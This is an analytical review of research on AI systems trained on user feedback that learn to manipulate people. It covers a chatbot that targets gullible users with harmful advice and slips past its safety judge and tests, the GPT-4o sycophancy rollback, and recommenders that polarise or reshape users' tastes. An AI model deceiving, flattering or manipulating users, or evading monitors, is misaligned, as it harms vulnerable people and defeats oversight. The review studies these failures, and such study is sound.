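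It failed in two different ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge worked as intended, and the conversations it let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's average. The chatbot became extreme anyway, and in therapy-talk the judge was eventually rejecting almost everything it produced. The LessWrong post suggests that, among the acceptable replies, slightly more indulgent ones still got better ratings than slightly stricter ones, and the chatbot extrapolated from that difference. If this is right, removing every harmful example isn't enough to make the training data safe. An operator would also have to check which kinds of harmless replies get better ratings, which is much harder.

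In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed the harm. For bookings, the researchers even showed it the failed tool call and told it that hiding errors from the user counts as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users who are talked out of a trip may never suspect anything, whereas they would discover a false booking when they arrived.

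### Why the standard tests missed it

The researchers ran the trained chatbots through three public tests. Two measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One of these checks whether a chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question after the user states an opinion, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. The third test measured toxic language. Training with only gameable users often made no difference to the scores. Chatbots trained on therapy-talk with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original chatbot.

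The chatbot's harmful behaviour carried over to kinds of problem it had not trained on, and sometimes to other environments, so it had not simply memorised a few bad replies. The tests missed this behaviour because their prompts contain nothing to suggest that the user can be exploited. Asked whether to try methamphetamine, the chatbot refuses to encourage it when the prompt has no notes about the user, but recommends the drug when two added lines describe a user who depends on the chatbot and takes its words as absolute truth. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour, though nobody planted this one.

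Safety data made the tests even less useful. In therapy-talk, it improved the chatbot's test scores but barely changed how the chatbot treated gameable users.

A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether the tests would work if the prompts included the notes of gameable users. The researchers expected much worse scores with the notes included, and thought an operator could feasibly run such tests periodically on every user's stored memory. They doubted that this would catch everything, because it resembles using the judge on live conversations, and the judge had missed the subtler behaviour.

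Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers asked it to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user, and only one reply in 20 advised against taking it. The ratings never covered reasoning text, so the training distorted the justifications without rewarding them. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

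### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users a few months later. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

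The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It did not separate the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes, so the episode does not show how much training on user feedback contributed.

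OpenAI's review before launch did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and its standard evaluations looked good. Users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the users' response. A live test like this would also favour a chatbot that exploits a few people. In the invented example above, the targeted policy beats the harmless one by 0.51 to 0.48.

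In its account, OpenAI doesn't say that the model singled out vulnerable users. The closest remark is that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of this happening broadly. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 500 million. Two per cent of that is ten million people, so even a small gameable minority would supply plenty of examples to learn from.

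The shorter post also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help with users who approve of bad advice now and regret it later. But an agent that maximises reward over a longer horizon may also gain by changing what its users like.

### When a recommender learns what suits everyone

Training a recommender on a personalised reward doesn't always make it more personal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a small language model to recommend Amazon products. Its reward came from a separate, fixed model that scores how well a product fits a user's history. They split each score into two parts:

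r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the average score of item i over many users' histories, and ε(u, i) is how much user u's score for that item differs from that average.

Training on the full score made the recommendations more uniform. In the main test on beauty products, with 15,750 users, the number of different products the recommender ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. On sports products it fell from 840 to 169. Accuracy on beauty products barely changed. The product the user chose next was in the top ten 8.5% of the time before training and 8.4% after. The scoring model put 3,407 different beauty products first when it ranked them itself, so the reward contained plenty of information about individual users that the recommender made little use of.

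The researchers then trained on each part separately. With the average alone, only 32 different beauty products ever came first, compared with 1,830 with the user-specific part alone. They conclude that the average contributes to the narrowing, but they don't work out how much.

This is a reason not to assume that every recommender trained on a personalised reward will find its gameable users. In the invented chatbot example, too, harmless replies to everyone already earn 0.48 of the possible 0.51, and a learner that finds this large shared gain may never learn the targeting that earns the remaining 0.03. But Li and colleagues used recorded data and a fixed scoring model, and no one in their experiment could be led to reward something harmful. The therapy chatbot's task was also easier, because its notes described the relevant trait in plain words.

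The proposed remedy is to subtract each item's average reward. On sports products, this raised the number of different first choices from 169 to 699, and rescaling the remainder as well raised it to 1,652. The corrected reward gives no credit for an item's general appeal, so the recommender has to get its reward from whatever sets a user apart. For the cyclist, that probably means recommending more bicycles. The experiment didn't test what the recommender would do with the compulsive gambler, who differs from other users in how he responds to betting.

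## Shaping the preferences the agent acts on

The therapy chatbot acted on gullibility its users already had. But in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that long-horizon training gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. A particular recommender has this incentive only if its reward rises because users change, rather than for some other reason while they happen to change.

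### Clicks that come by way of opinions

In the recommendation diagram, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues separate these two effects with a nested counterfactual, which gives one variable the value it would have had under a different decision and leaves everything else as it was.

In their example, an agent can show a user political or apolitical posts, and it shows political ones. The nested counterfactual is the number of clicks those political posts would get if the user held the opinions she would have had after seeing apolitical posts instead. Nobody could measure this number in a real person, but it can be calculated in a model.

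Suppose a run of political posts turns neutral users into partisans, while apolitical posts leave them neutral. Partisans click 30% of political posts and neutral users click 20%. Both groups click 25% of apolitical posts. The agent gets the most clicks by showing political posts, which users click 30% of the time once they become partisans. If the users had stayed neutral, they would have clicked only 20% of these posts. The change in opinions therefore accounts for ten clicks per hundred posts.

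A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation and an alternative decision d for which

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Here U is the reward, pa is what the agent observes before it decides, and X_d is the value X would take if the agent chose d. U_{X_d} is the reward the agent would get if X took that value but its decision otherwise stayed the same. In the example, X is the user's influenced opinions and d is showing apolitical posts. The left side is 20% and the right side is 30%, so the incentive exists.

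The formula has a "not equal" sign rather than a "less than" sign, so it also covers influence that reduces the agent's clicks. Suppose political posts bored people, and their click rate on such posts fell from 40% to 30%. The agent would still show them, because 30% is higher than 25%, but the change in opinions would lower its click rate by ten percentage points. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower term, "instrumental goal", for cases where the agent has a control incentive on the variable and the particular influence raises its expected reward.

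Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The recommendation diagram has a path from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to clicks, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It can't have one on the user's original opinions or the platform's model of them, because no path leads from the posts to either.

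As with response incentives, the path makes the incentive possible but does not guarantee it. If partisan and neutral users clicked political posts equally often, the agent would gain nothing by making neutral users partisan. Everitt and colleagues suggest that shaping could increase clicks because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click. The agent could then get more clicks by adding posts that stir up strong emotions.

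### What the agent would gain from, and what it changes anyway

An agent could benefit from a change that it can't bring about. A variable has positive value of control if letting the agent also decide how that variable gets its value would raise its maximum expected reward. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to cause one. They redefined control incentives because the earlier definition counted such cases and so overstated what shapes an agent's behaviour.

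In the recommendation diagram, every node except the decision admits positive value of control. In the earlier example, half of users lean left, the platform's model correctly infers the leaning of 80% of all users, and the agent gets clicks on 26% of posts. If the agent could make everyone arrive leaning left, it could show them all left-wing posts and get clicks on 30%. But it cannot change the opinions people arrive with, so this possible gain does not affect what it shows.

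A side effect, by contrast, is a change the agent makes but gains nothing from. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition of a control incentive. Even if every optimal policy changes a variable in the same way, the agent has no control incentive on it unless that variable affects reward.

| | Can the agent change it? | Does the change affect its reward? | Example |
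| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of control without a control incentive | No | It would | The user's politics on arrival |
| Instrumental control incentive | Yes | Yes | Opinions that the posts alter and that affect counted clicks |
| Side effect | Yes | No | The gambler's savings, if they don't affect what he clicks |

The same change in a user can fall into different rows depending on the system. If a feed gives someone a taste for cookery videos, the new taste can increase the reward of an agent trained to maximise total clicks over a month, but it is only a side effect for a static predictor.

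Making a recommender short-sighted removes its incentive to change users' preferences, but it may still change them. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) objects to proposals for short-sighted recommenders because such recommenders can also cause systematic and undesirable preference shifts.

### Tastes that grow without a plan

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated shifts in a user's preferences in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Their model has one user, whose interest in each item is a number. A higher number makes a click more likely. At each of 5,000 steps, the recommender shows the user five of 100 items. Clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by a small amount that differs between items, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. For about half the items the amount is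 negative, so each click makes the user like the item a little less.

They compared five recommenders. From the fastest to the slowest drift in the user's interests, these were:

1. The "Optimal Oracle" knows how strongly a click on each item reinforces the user's interest in it, and always shows the five with the strongest effect.
2. The "Oracle" knows the user's present interests and shows the five items the user likes most.
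3. Thompson sampling is a bandit method that learns from the user's clicks.
4. UCB is another bandit method, which explores unfamiliar items more.
5. The random recommender ignores the user altogether.

The user's interests drifted under all five recommenders, even the random one. Under the other four, the user's strongest interests and the items shown both soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items.

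Only the Optimal Oracle, which Jiang and colleagues describe as maximising long-term engagement, picks items for their effect on the user. It produced by far the fastest drift, which suggests that planning can make shaping much worse. But the Oracle, which just shows people what they already like, produced the second fastest. Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's choices sped up the drift, because the noise led it to items with stronger reinforcement than its original picks. More noise slowed the drift again.

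The extremes depend a lot on the assumptions that each click has the same effect however strong the user's interest already is, and that nothing outside the feed counteracts the drift. Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration slows the drift, especially with a steady supply of new items, because the recommender then has less need to repeat items.

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Facebook and Harvard (2021) object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses a like for one item to predict whether the user will like similar ones. They studied matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. The system combines the two lists into a score, then converts it into a predicted chance that the user will like the item.

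The main assumption Kalimeris and colleagues make is that people like good matches slightly more often than the system predicts, and poor matches slightly less often. Suppose the system predicts that someone will like 60% of a certain kind of video, but she has warmed to them a little and likes 62%. The system raises its prediction, which also makes such videos more likely to appear, and by then she likes slightly more of them than the new prediction. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that each update is expected to increase the overall size of the list of numbers that records a user's tastes, unless the list starts at zero, meaning the system has recorded no tastes for that user.

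None of this involves planning, because each update only corrects the system's predictions using responses it has already received. But the proof depends on the user's preference always staying slightly ahead of the system's prediction, so the loop would stop if, for example, the user got bored once the prediction reached 62%.

Facebook's plain-language summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* by Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), describes simulations with a category of problematic content. If a user started with some liking for this content, the system recommended it more and more often, even when it was rare in the catalogue. Facebook also ran a live test on people who consistently saw many videos with borderline nudity. Ranking these videos lower reduced exposure to them and raised overall engagement by 2%.

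If feeding that taste had been earning Facebook engagement, engagement would probably have fallen. The result is therefore more consistent with a side effect than an incentive, at least for that kind of video and that measure of engagement. It isn't strong evidence about shaping, because the reported results don't show whether anyone's tastes had changed. The users may have liked the videos less than the system predicted.

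Models of this kind may also exaggerate how much recommenders steer people. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West point out that automated audits reach increasingly extreme content by blindly following recommendations, while records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content by other routes, such as other websites. A simulated user who sees only the feed behaves much more like these audits than like a real user.

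### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user's opinions or preferences to increase engagement. In their model, the agent may have a control incentive on the user's hidden interests, because articles can change those interests, which affect later clicks.

User tampering is called learnable for an algorithm if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some point, meaning that its recommendations can change those interests and the change would raise its expected reward. The algorithm may still never learn to do it, for instance because it has too little data to detect the effect.

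An algorithm exploits user tampering if its learned policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

The agent with the political posts exploits user tampering. If its posts couldn't change anyone's opinions, users would click 20% of political posts and 25% of apolitical ones, so it would show the apolitical ones. But if users clicked only 15% of apolitical posts, the agent would show political posts whether or not they could change opinions. It would still get ten clicks per hundred posts from the partisans it created, and it would still have a control incentive on opinions, but by this definition it would not be exploiting user tampering. The definition covers only cases where the influence changes what the agent does, so it leaves out an agent that profits from influence it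 would have had anyway.

Comparing the two policies can also make ordinary adaptation to changed users look like shaping. In a world where recommendations polarise people, a bandit learns from the clicks of polarised people. It may therefore recommend something different to a user with a given history than it would have learned to recommend in the other world, even though its training never rewarded it for polarising anyone. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the definition for reinforcement learning, where the incentive can be real, but there too a difference between π and π′ can mix shaping with adaptation. A clearer sign of shaping is an agent that has already learned what a user likes and still gives up clicks now to get more later.

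### Why the reward function stays intact

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is not a kind of reward-function tampering, in which an agent changes how its own reward function scores outcomes. The two are easy to confuse because the user's response decides the reward.

A household robot might earn reward for tidiness. Its owner has a fixed standard, which the robot has to estimate from her answers to its questions. The robot scores itself by this estimate, so it can earn more reward by asking leading questions until the estimate settles on a laxer standard. This is reward-function tampering, because the robot has distorted the scoring while the owner's actual standard has stayed the same.

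A recommender that gets 1 for each click and 0 otherwise can't change that reward rule by influencing the user, because a click counts as 1 whatever the user's opinions are. The agent changes the chance of a click, which is part of the transition function in a Markov decision process. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore class user tampering as transition tampering. The user's clicks also don't reflect a fixed standard that the agent could misjudge. If political posts have made a user partisan, for example, she really is more interested in politics than she was before.

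The classification matters because several proposed remedies for reward-function tampering require uninformativity, which means that the true hidden parameters have no causal effect on what the agent records next. In a recommender, the hidden parameters are the user's interests, and the agent records clicks. If interests had no effect on clicks, the agent could never learn what to recommend. Another remedy, which rewards the agent for predicted rather than actual clicks, does not require uninformativity but has other difficulties.

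Remedies that need uninformativity would still fail if we counted the user's judgement as part of the reward function, which seems natural when the reward is a rating from 1 to 10. The user's interests would affect the ratings either way.

### An outer loop around a short-sighted learner

A causal diagram can show that an agent would gain by changing its users, but not whether a particular training method will lead the agent to learn this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using learners that were meant to maximise only immediate reward.

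A recommender whose operator judges it by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Changing its users is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such shifts can be good. For example, a working collision alarm changes the traffic data by preventing crashes.

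In a recommender, the shift can be a change in people's tastes or in who uses the service. A feed that drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict will become more accurate without targeting those users or shaping anyone's preferences.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. They call it revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A learner that does learn the behaviour pursues the incentive. By these definitions, a bandit's incentive to change its users is usually present but hidden. Operators can rely on the incentive staying hidden without knowing what keeps it hidden, and a seemingly harmless change to the training may then reveal it.

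Their main unit test, a tiny task built to detect one behaviour, is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. For a recommender, cooperating would be like showing someone a less clickable article today to make them a keener user tomorrow. The learners had a discount factor γ of zero, so a learner passed the test if it defected.

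The other test was a prediction problem with two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero on the next step, which makes it very easy to predict. A learner that guesses this high is accepting a worse prediction now to get easier ones later, and it fails the test to the extent that it does this.

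Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, measured in steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly alters the settings of all of them. The learners were as short-sighted as before and had the same rewards, but many now failed. Failures were more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners to copy, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

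Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the outer loop optimises over a longer time horizon than the learners do. A learner that happened to cooperate earlier in an interval does better at the end of it, so the loop copies that learner. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

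But population-based training caused failures even with intervals of one step. The other explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to be in the better position and to score higher. Q-learning can learn the same correlation without an outer loop. With γ at zero, it averages the rewards that have followed each action. Because it usually repeats its last action, it mostly records cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, and defecting after defection, which earns −½.

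In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning learned to cooperate most of the time. The evidence is fragile because Krueger and colleagues had to start each learner in the cooperative state and give it one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. Still, the runs show that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

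#### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. Users of her type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how interested they were in the top article, and their interest in that type of article goes up. This increase in interest reflects the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more if they have seen it before.

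The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict which article the user would click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 such networks, with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times. In population-based training, an outer loop copied the most accurate networks every ten steps.

With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. User interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

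A more accurate recommender might change its users more for reasons unrelated to the incentive, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. The outer loop was associated with larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders can exploit the incentive.

The researchers built these shifts into their simulation, which they call extremely crude, and tested only whether the outer loop increases them. The pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

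#### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to hide the incentive again. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that cooperates moves on before it can benefit, and the next one to arrive gets the better position. The outer loop is then less likely to copy the cooperator.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

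The method failed in the news feed. With the outer loop, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies of the feed become different over time and a recommender that has adapted to one set of users then has to serve another. Real groups of users also differ, so a platform would probably have the same problem.

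Kasirzadeh and Evans object that small networks with population-based training don't represent the reinforcement-learning recommenders now in use. That is fair, but an outer loop doesn't have to be an algorithm. A company that runs several versions of a recommender for weeks and keeps the one with the best retention is also selecting, and it may be doing so over a longer period than each version is trained to consider. If each version keeps the same users throughout the test, it benefits from any change it makes to them. The selection is much weaker when a company compares only two or three versions. In the unit tests, population-based training needed large populations and short intervals to produce much cooperation.

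## When shaping earns more than targeting

To shape a user's preferences, an agent may first have to show the user things they don't much like. It loses clicks while it does this, but may gain more later. A small invented example shows how many later steps it needs to gain back more than it lost.

### The break-even horizon

Suppose the agent already knows what a user likes and will make T recommendations. If it targets, it shows the user's favourite kind of article every time and gets clicks at rate p. If it shapes, it uses the first k recommendations to show articles that get clicks at a lower rate s but strengthen the user's taste for the favourite kind. It then shows the favourite kind for the remaining T − k recommendations and gets clicks at rate p + d.

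Targeting earns pT clicks on average, and shaping earns sk + (p + d)(T − k). Shaping is therefore ahead by

d(T − k) − (p − s)k

Here d(T − k) is the number of clicks gained after the push, and (p − s)k is the number given up during it. The gain is larger when

T > k(1 + (p − s)/d)

With p = 0.4, s = 0.1, d = 0.2 and k = 8, the agent loses 2.4 clicks during the 8-step push and then gains an extra 0.2 clicks per step. It recovers the loss after 12 more steps, so it breaks even at T = 20.

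| Steps (T) | Clicks from targeting | Clicks from shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

If the steps never end, the discount factor γ determines whether shaping earns more than targeting. The steps after the push carry a share γᵏ of the total weight, and shaping earns more if this share exceeds (p − s)/(p − s + d). With these numbers, γ⁸ has to exceed 0.6, so γ has to exceed about 0.938. At 0.75, the value Pinterest used, shaping would earn more only if the push took a single step. At the political feed's 0.999, it would earn more with a push of up to 510 steps.

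The formula assumes a push of fixed length. Suppose instead that each pushing article raises the later click rate by 0.025, and the agent can stop pushing at any step. Pushing is worth most at the start, when many steps remain to benefit from it, and nothing at the last step. With 30 steps, the best plan is nine pushing articles followed by 21 favourites, which earns barely more reward than the plan with eight. But a single pushing article already increases total reward at T = 14, so an agent that can push a little will start pushing at shorter horizons than the formula suggests.

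The example also assumes that the new taste lasts and that the user stays. If the extra clicks faded by 10% per step after the push, they would never total more than 2.0. The push itself reduces clicks by 2.4, so shaping would earn less than targeting at any horizon. If more than about 15% of users left at the end of the push, shaping would earn less than targeting even at T = 30.

### Does the agent need to know the user?

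Suppose half of users are left-wing and half right-wing. Each clicks 40% of articles from their own side and 10% from the other. Only articles from the opposing side work as a push, so the agent needs right-wing articles to push a left-wing user and left-wing articles to push a right-wing one. Over 30 steps it can expect the following clicks:

| | Doesn't know the user's side | Knows the user's side |
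| --- | --- | --- |
| No push | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Push | 9.7 | 14.0 |

An agent that doesn't know the user's side might show everyone eight right-wing articles and then 22 left-wing ones. It would earn 14.0 from left-wing users but only 5.4 from right-wing users, which averages 9.7. It needs both inference and shaping to reach 14.0, so the two are complements. (Economists use the word more strictly, for things that each make the other more valuable. With these numbers that holds only above 32 steps, because an agent that can't tell users apart loses nothing by showing the "wrong" articles.)

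But the agent needs time to find out the user's side. If it spends eight steps showing both sides equally, 22 steps remain, in which shaping earns 9.2 clicks and targeting earns 8.8. This reduces shaping's advantage from 2.0 clicks to 0.4. If finding out the user's side took more than ten steps, shaping would earn fewer clicks than targeting.

Shaping can also replace inference. Suppose seeing one kind of content makes every user like it more. Half of users initially click it 40% of the time and the rest 10%, but after seeing eight such items, everyone clicks it 60% of the time. An agent that shows this content to everyone gets an average of 0.25 clicks per user per step for the first eight steps and 0.6 for the next 22, a total of 15.2 clicks per user.

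Perfect targeting without shaping would earn only 12.0. Knowing each user's starting taste wouldn't help the agent that shapes, because the same plan is best for every user. That plan earns 16.4 from users who liked the content at the start and 14.0 from those who didn't. The starting taste therefore has no response incentive, even though the agent later changes every user's taste.

In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, users drift towards whatever the system recommends, which is the attraction this case depends on. When one kind of content attracts everyone, users become more alike, whereas in the earlier case opposing content drives people away and they end up further apart.

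### The simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning algorithm would discover a push for itself in their 30-step political feed. Each simulated user has three hidden click probabilities, one for each source, and the researchers trained the agent on five users:

| User | Left-wing articles | Centrist articles | Right-wing articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
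| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the simulation, opposing content polarises users. Each time a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, while centrist users' probabilities don't change. The rule is based on a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. The researchers capped every probability at 0.75, an arbitrary limit, because they thought it unrealistic for someone to click every article from their own side.

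An average factor above 1 isn't enough to make a push worthwhile. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. Even with 29 steps left, that article has to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles by about 2.6% to make up for the loss. But a push that took this user to the cap could last 16 of the 30 steps and still yield more expected clicks than targeting.

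Each training episode began with a user drawn at random from the five. Kasirzadeh and Evans used plain Q-learning, although large platforms would need deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. They chose the plain version because it provably converges towards the optimal policy, whereas deep Q-learning might settle on a harmless policy with a good reward and miss one that polarises users and earns more.

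That guarantee doesn't quite apply here. It requires the state to include everything about the past that matters for the next click, and the six counters of articles shown and clicked leave out the order of events. Three clicks on left-wing articles can predict a different next click depending on whether they came before or after a run of right-wing articles. The learned policy may therefore not be the best one.

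After training, the researchers ran the policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it went through three phases:

1. Profile. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, the agent shows mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's clicks reveal their leaning.
2. Polarise. In the second quarter, it shows mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicks.
3. Satisfy. In the second half, it shows mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicks more often.

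Right-wing users got the same treatment with left and right reversed, so the agent had not simply learned to move everyone to the left. But no article could change the centrist user's tastes, and the agent mostly showed this user what they already liked.

The polarising phase is good evidence of shaping, because the agent gives up clicks after it has learned what the user likes. Exploration is unlikely to explain why the agent spends a quarter of an episode showing articles from the side the user doesn't favour.

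Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran the policy with users who were not in its training. One of them clicks half of all left-wing articles and almost nothing else, and two others lean to one side but avoid the centre. The same three phases appeared. This is a milder test than it sounds, because the agent is never told which user it has. It looks up the counters in its table, and a new user produces many of the same counts as the training users did.

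### A baseline that earns about as much

The researchers compared the learned policy with a recommender that always chose at random and with a better, bandit-like baseline. This baseline picks the first ten articles at random, then shows whichever source has had the highest click rate so far. It earned a similar total to the learned policy.

This suggests that deliberate shaping added little in this environment, so an operator could have given it up and lost few clicks. It doesn't rule out that changing users increased clicks, because the baseline changes them too. About a third of the baseline's ten random articles come from the opposing side, and each of those polarises the user.

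With the invented numbers from earlier, where each opposing article adds 0.025, the baseline would get about two clicks from the strong left user in the random phase. If it then picked the right source, it would get clicks on about 48% of the remaining 20 articles, for a total of 11.7. Without the accidental push, the total would be 10.0. The plan that profiles for eight steps and then pushes for eight gets about 11.2. Random exploration does surprisingly well because it profiles and pushes at the same time.

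An agent may learn to manipulate users even when less manipulative policies would earn similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their agent several times, and it settled on the polarising policy each time. They regard training's failure to find the less manipulative policies as an added reason for concern.

Measuring how much reward came from shaping itself would require a different comparison. The obvious candidate is an agent that profiles the user and then only satisfies their existing tastes. Another, used in the researchers' definition of exploitation, is an agent trained the same way in a world where articles don't affect tastes.

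### What the result depends on

The researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learner can find and use such an effect, not that real users have it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews earlier simulations and concludes that modelling choices strongly affect their outcomes. Several choices in the polarisation simulation favour shaping: tastes never drift back, users never leave, and an article affects users whether or not they click it.

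The last of these matters a great deal. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a recommendation affects an opinion directly only if the user consumes it. Suppose the invented push worked the same way and took eight clicked articles to change the user. At a click rate of 10%, the agent would have to show about 80 articles, and break-even would move from 20 steps to 200.

The users in that study can also reject some content to limit how far their opinions drift. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) likewise finds that people can prevent persuasion by adjusting what they consume. If someone skips half of the articles that would have changed them, the recommender takes twice as long to change them.

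The environment is also tiny. The six counters allow about 1.9 million states, with three possible actions in each, and a computer can replay a feed this small as many times as needed. A real platform has far more items and much noisier data.

Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation gives little evidence of how user tampering would look in practice. They suggest testing more sources, longer episodes, deep Q-learning, more realistic effects on users, and users whose tastes also change for outside reasons. By the break-even formula, longer episodes would favour shaping. Outside influences would probably weaken it, since they could undo the agent's changes to users' tastes.

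### Simulations with richer users

Sparr (2022) took up several of these suggestions in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which simulated users whose political beliefs lie on a scale from −1 to 1. Articles close to a user's belief pull the user toward them, and distant ones push the user away. This effect grows as the user clicks more, to represent growing trust in the platform. Ignored articles lower the user's satisfaction, and dissatisfied users may leave for good.

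Sparr trained deep Q-learning agents with three different rewards and tested them on 1,000 users for up to 500 recommendations each:

| Agent | Share of articles clicked | Share of users who left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 17% | 100% |
| Simple baseline: explore for 25 articles, then show the best category | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for every click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles | 59% | 18% |
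| Rewarded only for clicks on neutral and mildly partisan articles | 51% | 23% |

The agent rewarded for every click shifted users' beliefs only a little on average. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief, and its maximum is the same for moderates and extremists. Shifting a user's belief therefore doesn't make them more likely to click, so d is about zero and no horizon is long enough for a push to increase total reward. As a side effect, however, no far-right users remained at the end, apparently because the agent showed them the same articles as other right-wing users.

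The agent rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles shifted users' preferences by showing mildly partisan users mildly partisan articles until they trusted the platform, then switching to extreme ones. Most of the users who stayed ended up near −0.8 or 0.8, although about half of those who started in the centre quit the platform. Sparr takes the lower click rates and the departures as an argument against deploying such agents. But the polarising agent's click rate was only one percentage point below that of the agent rewarded for every click, so an operator who wanted to polarise users for some other reason would have given up very little.

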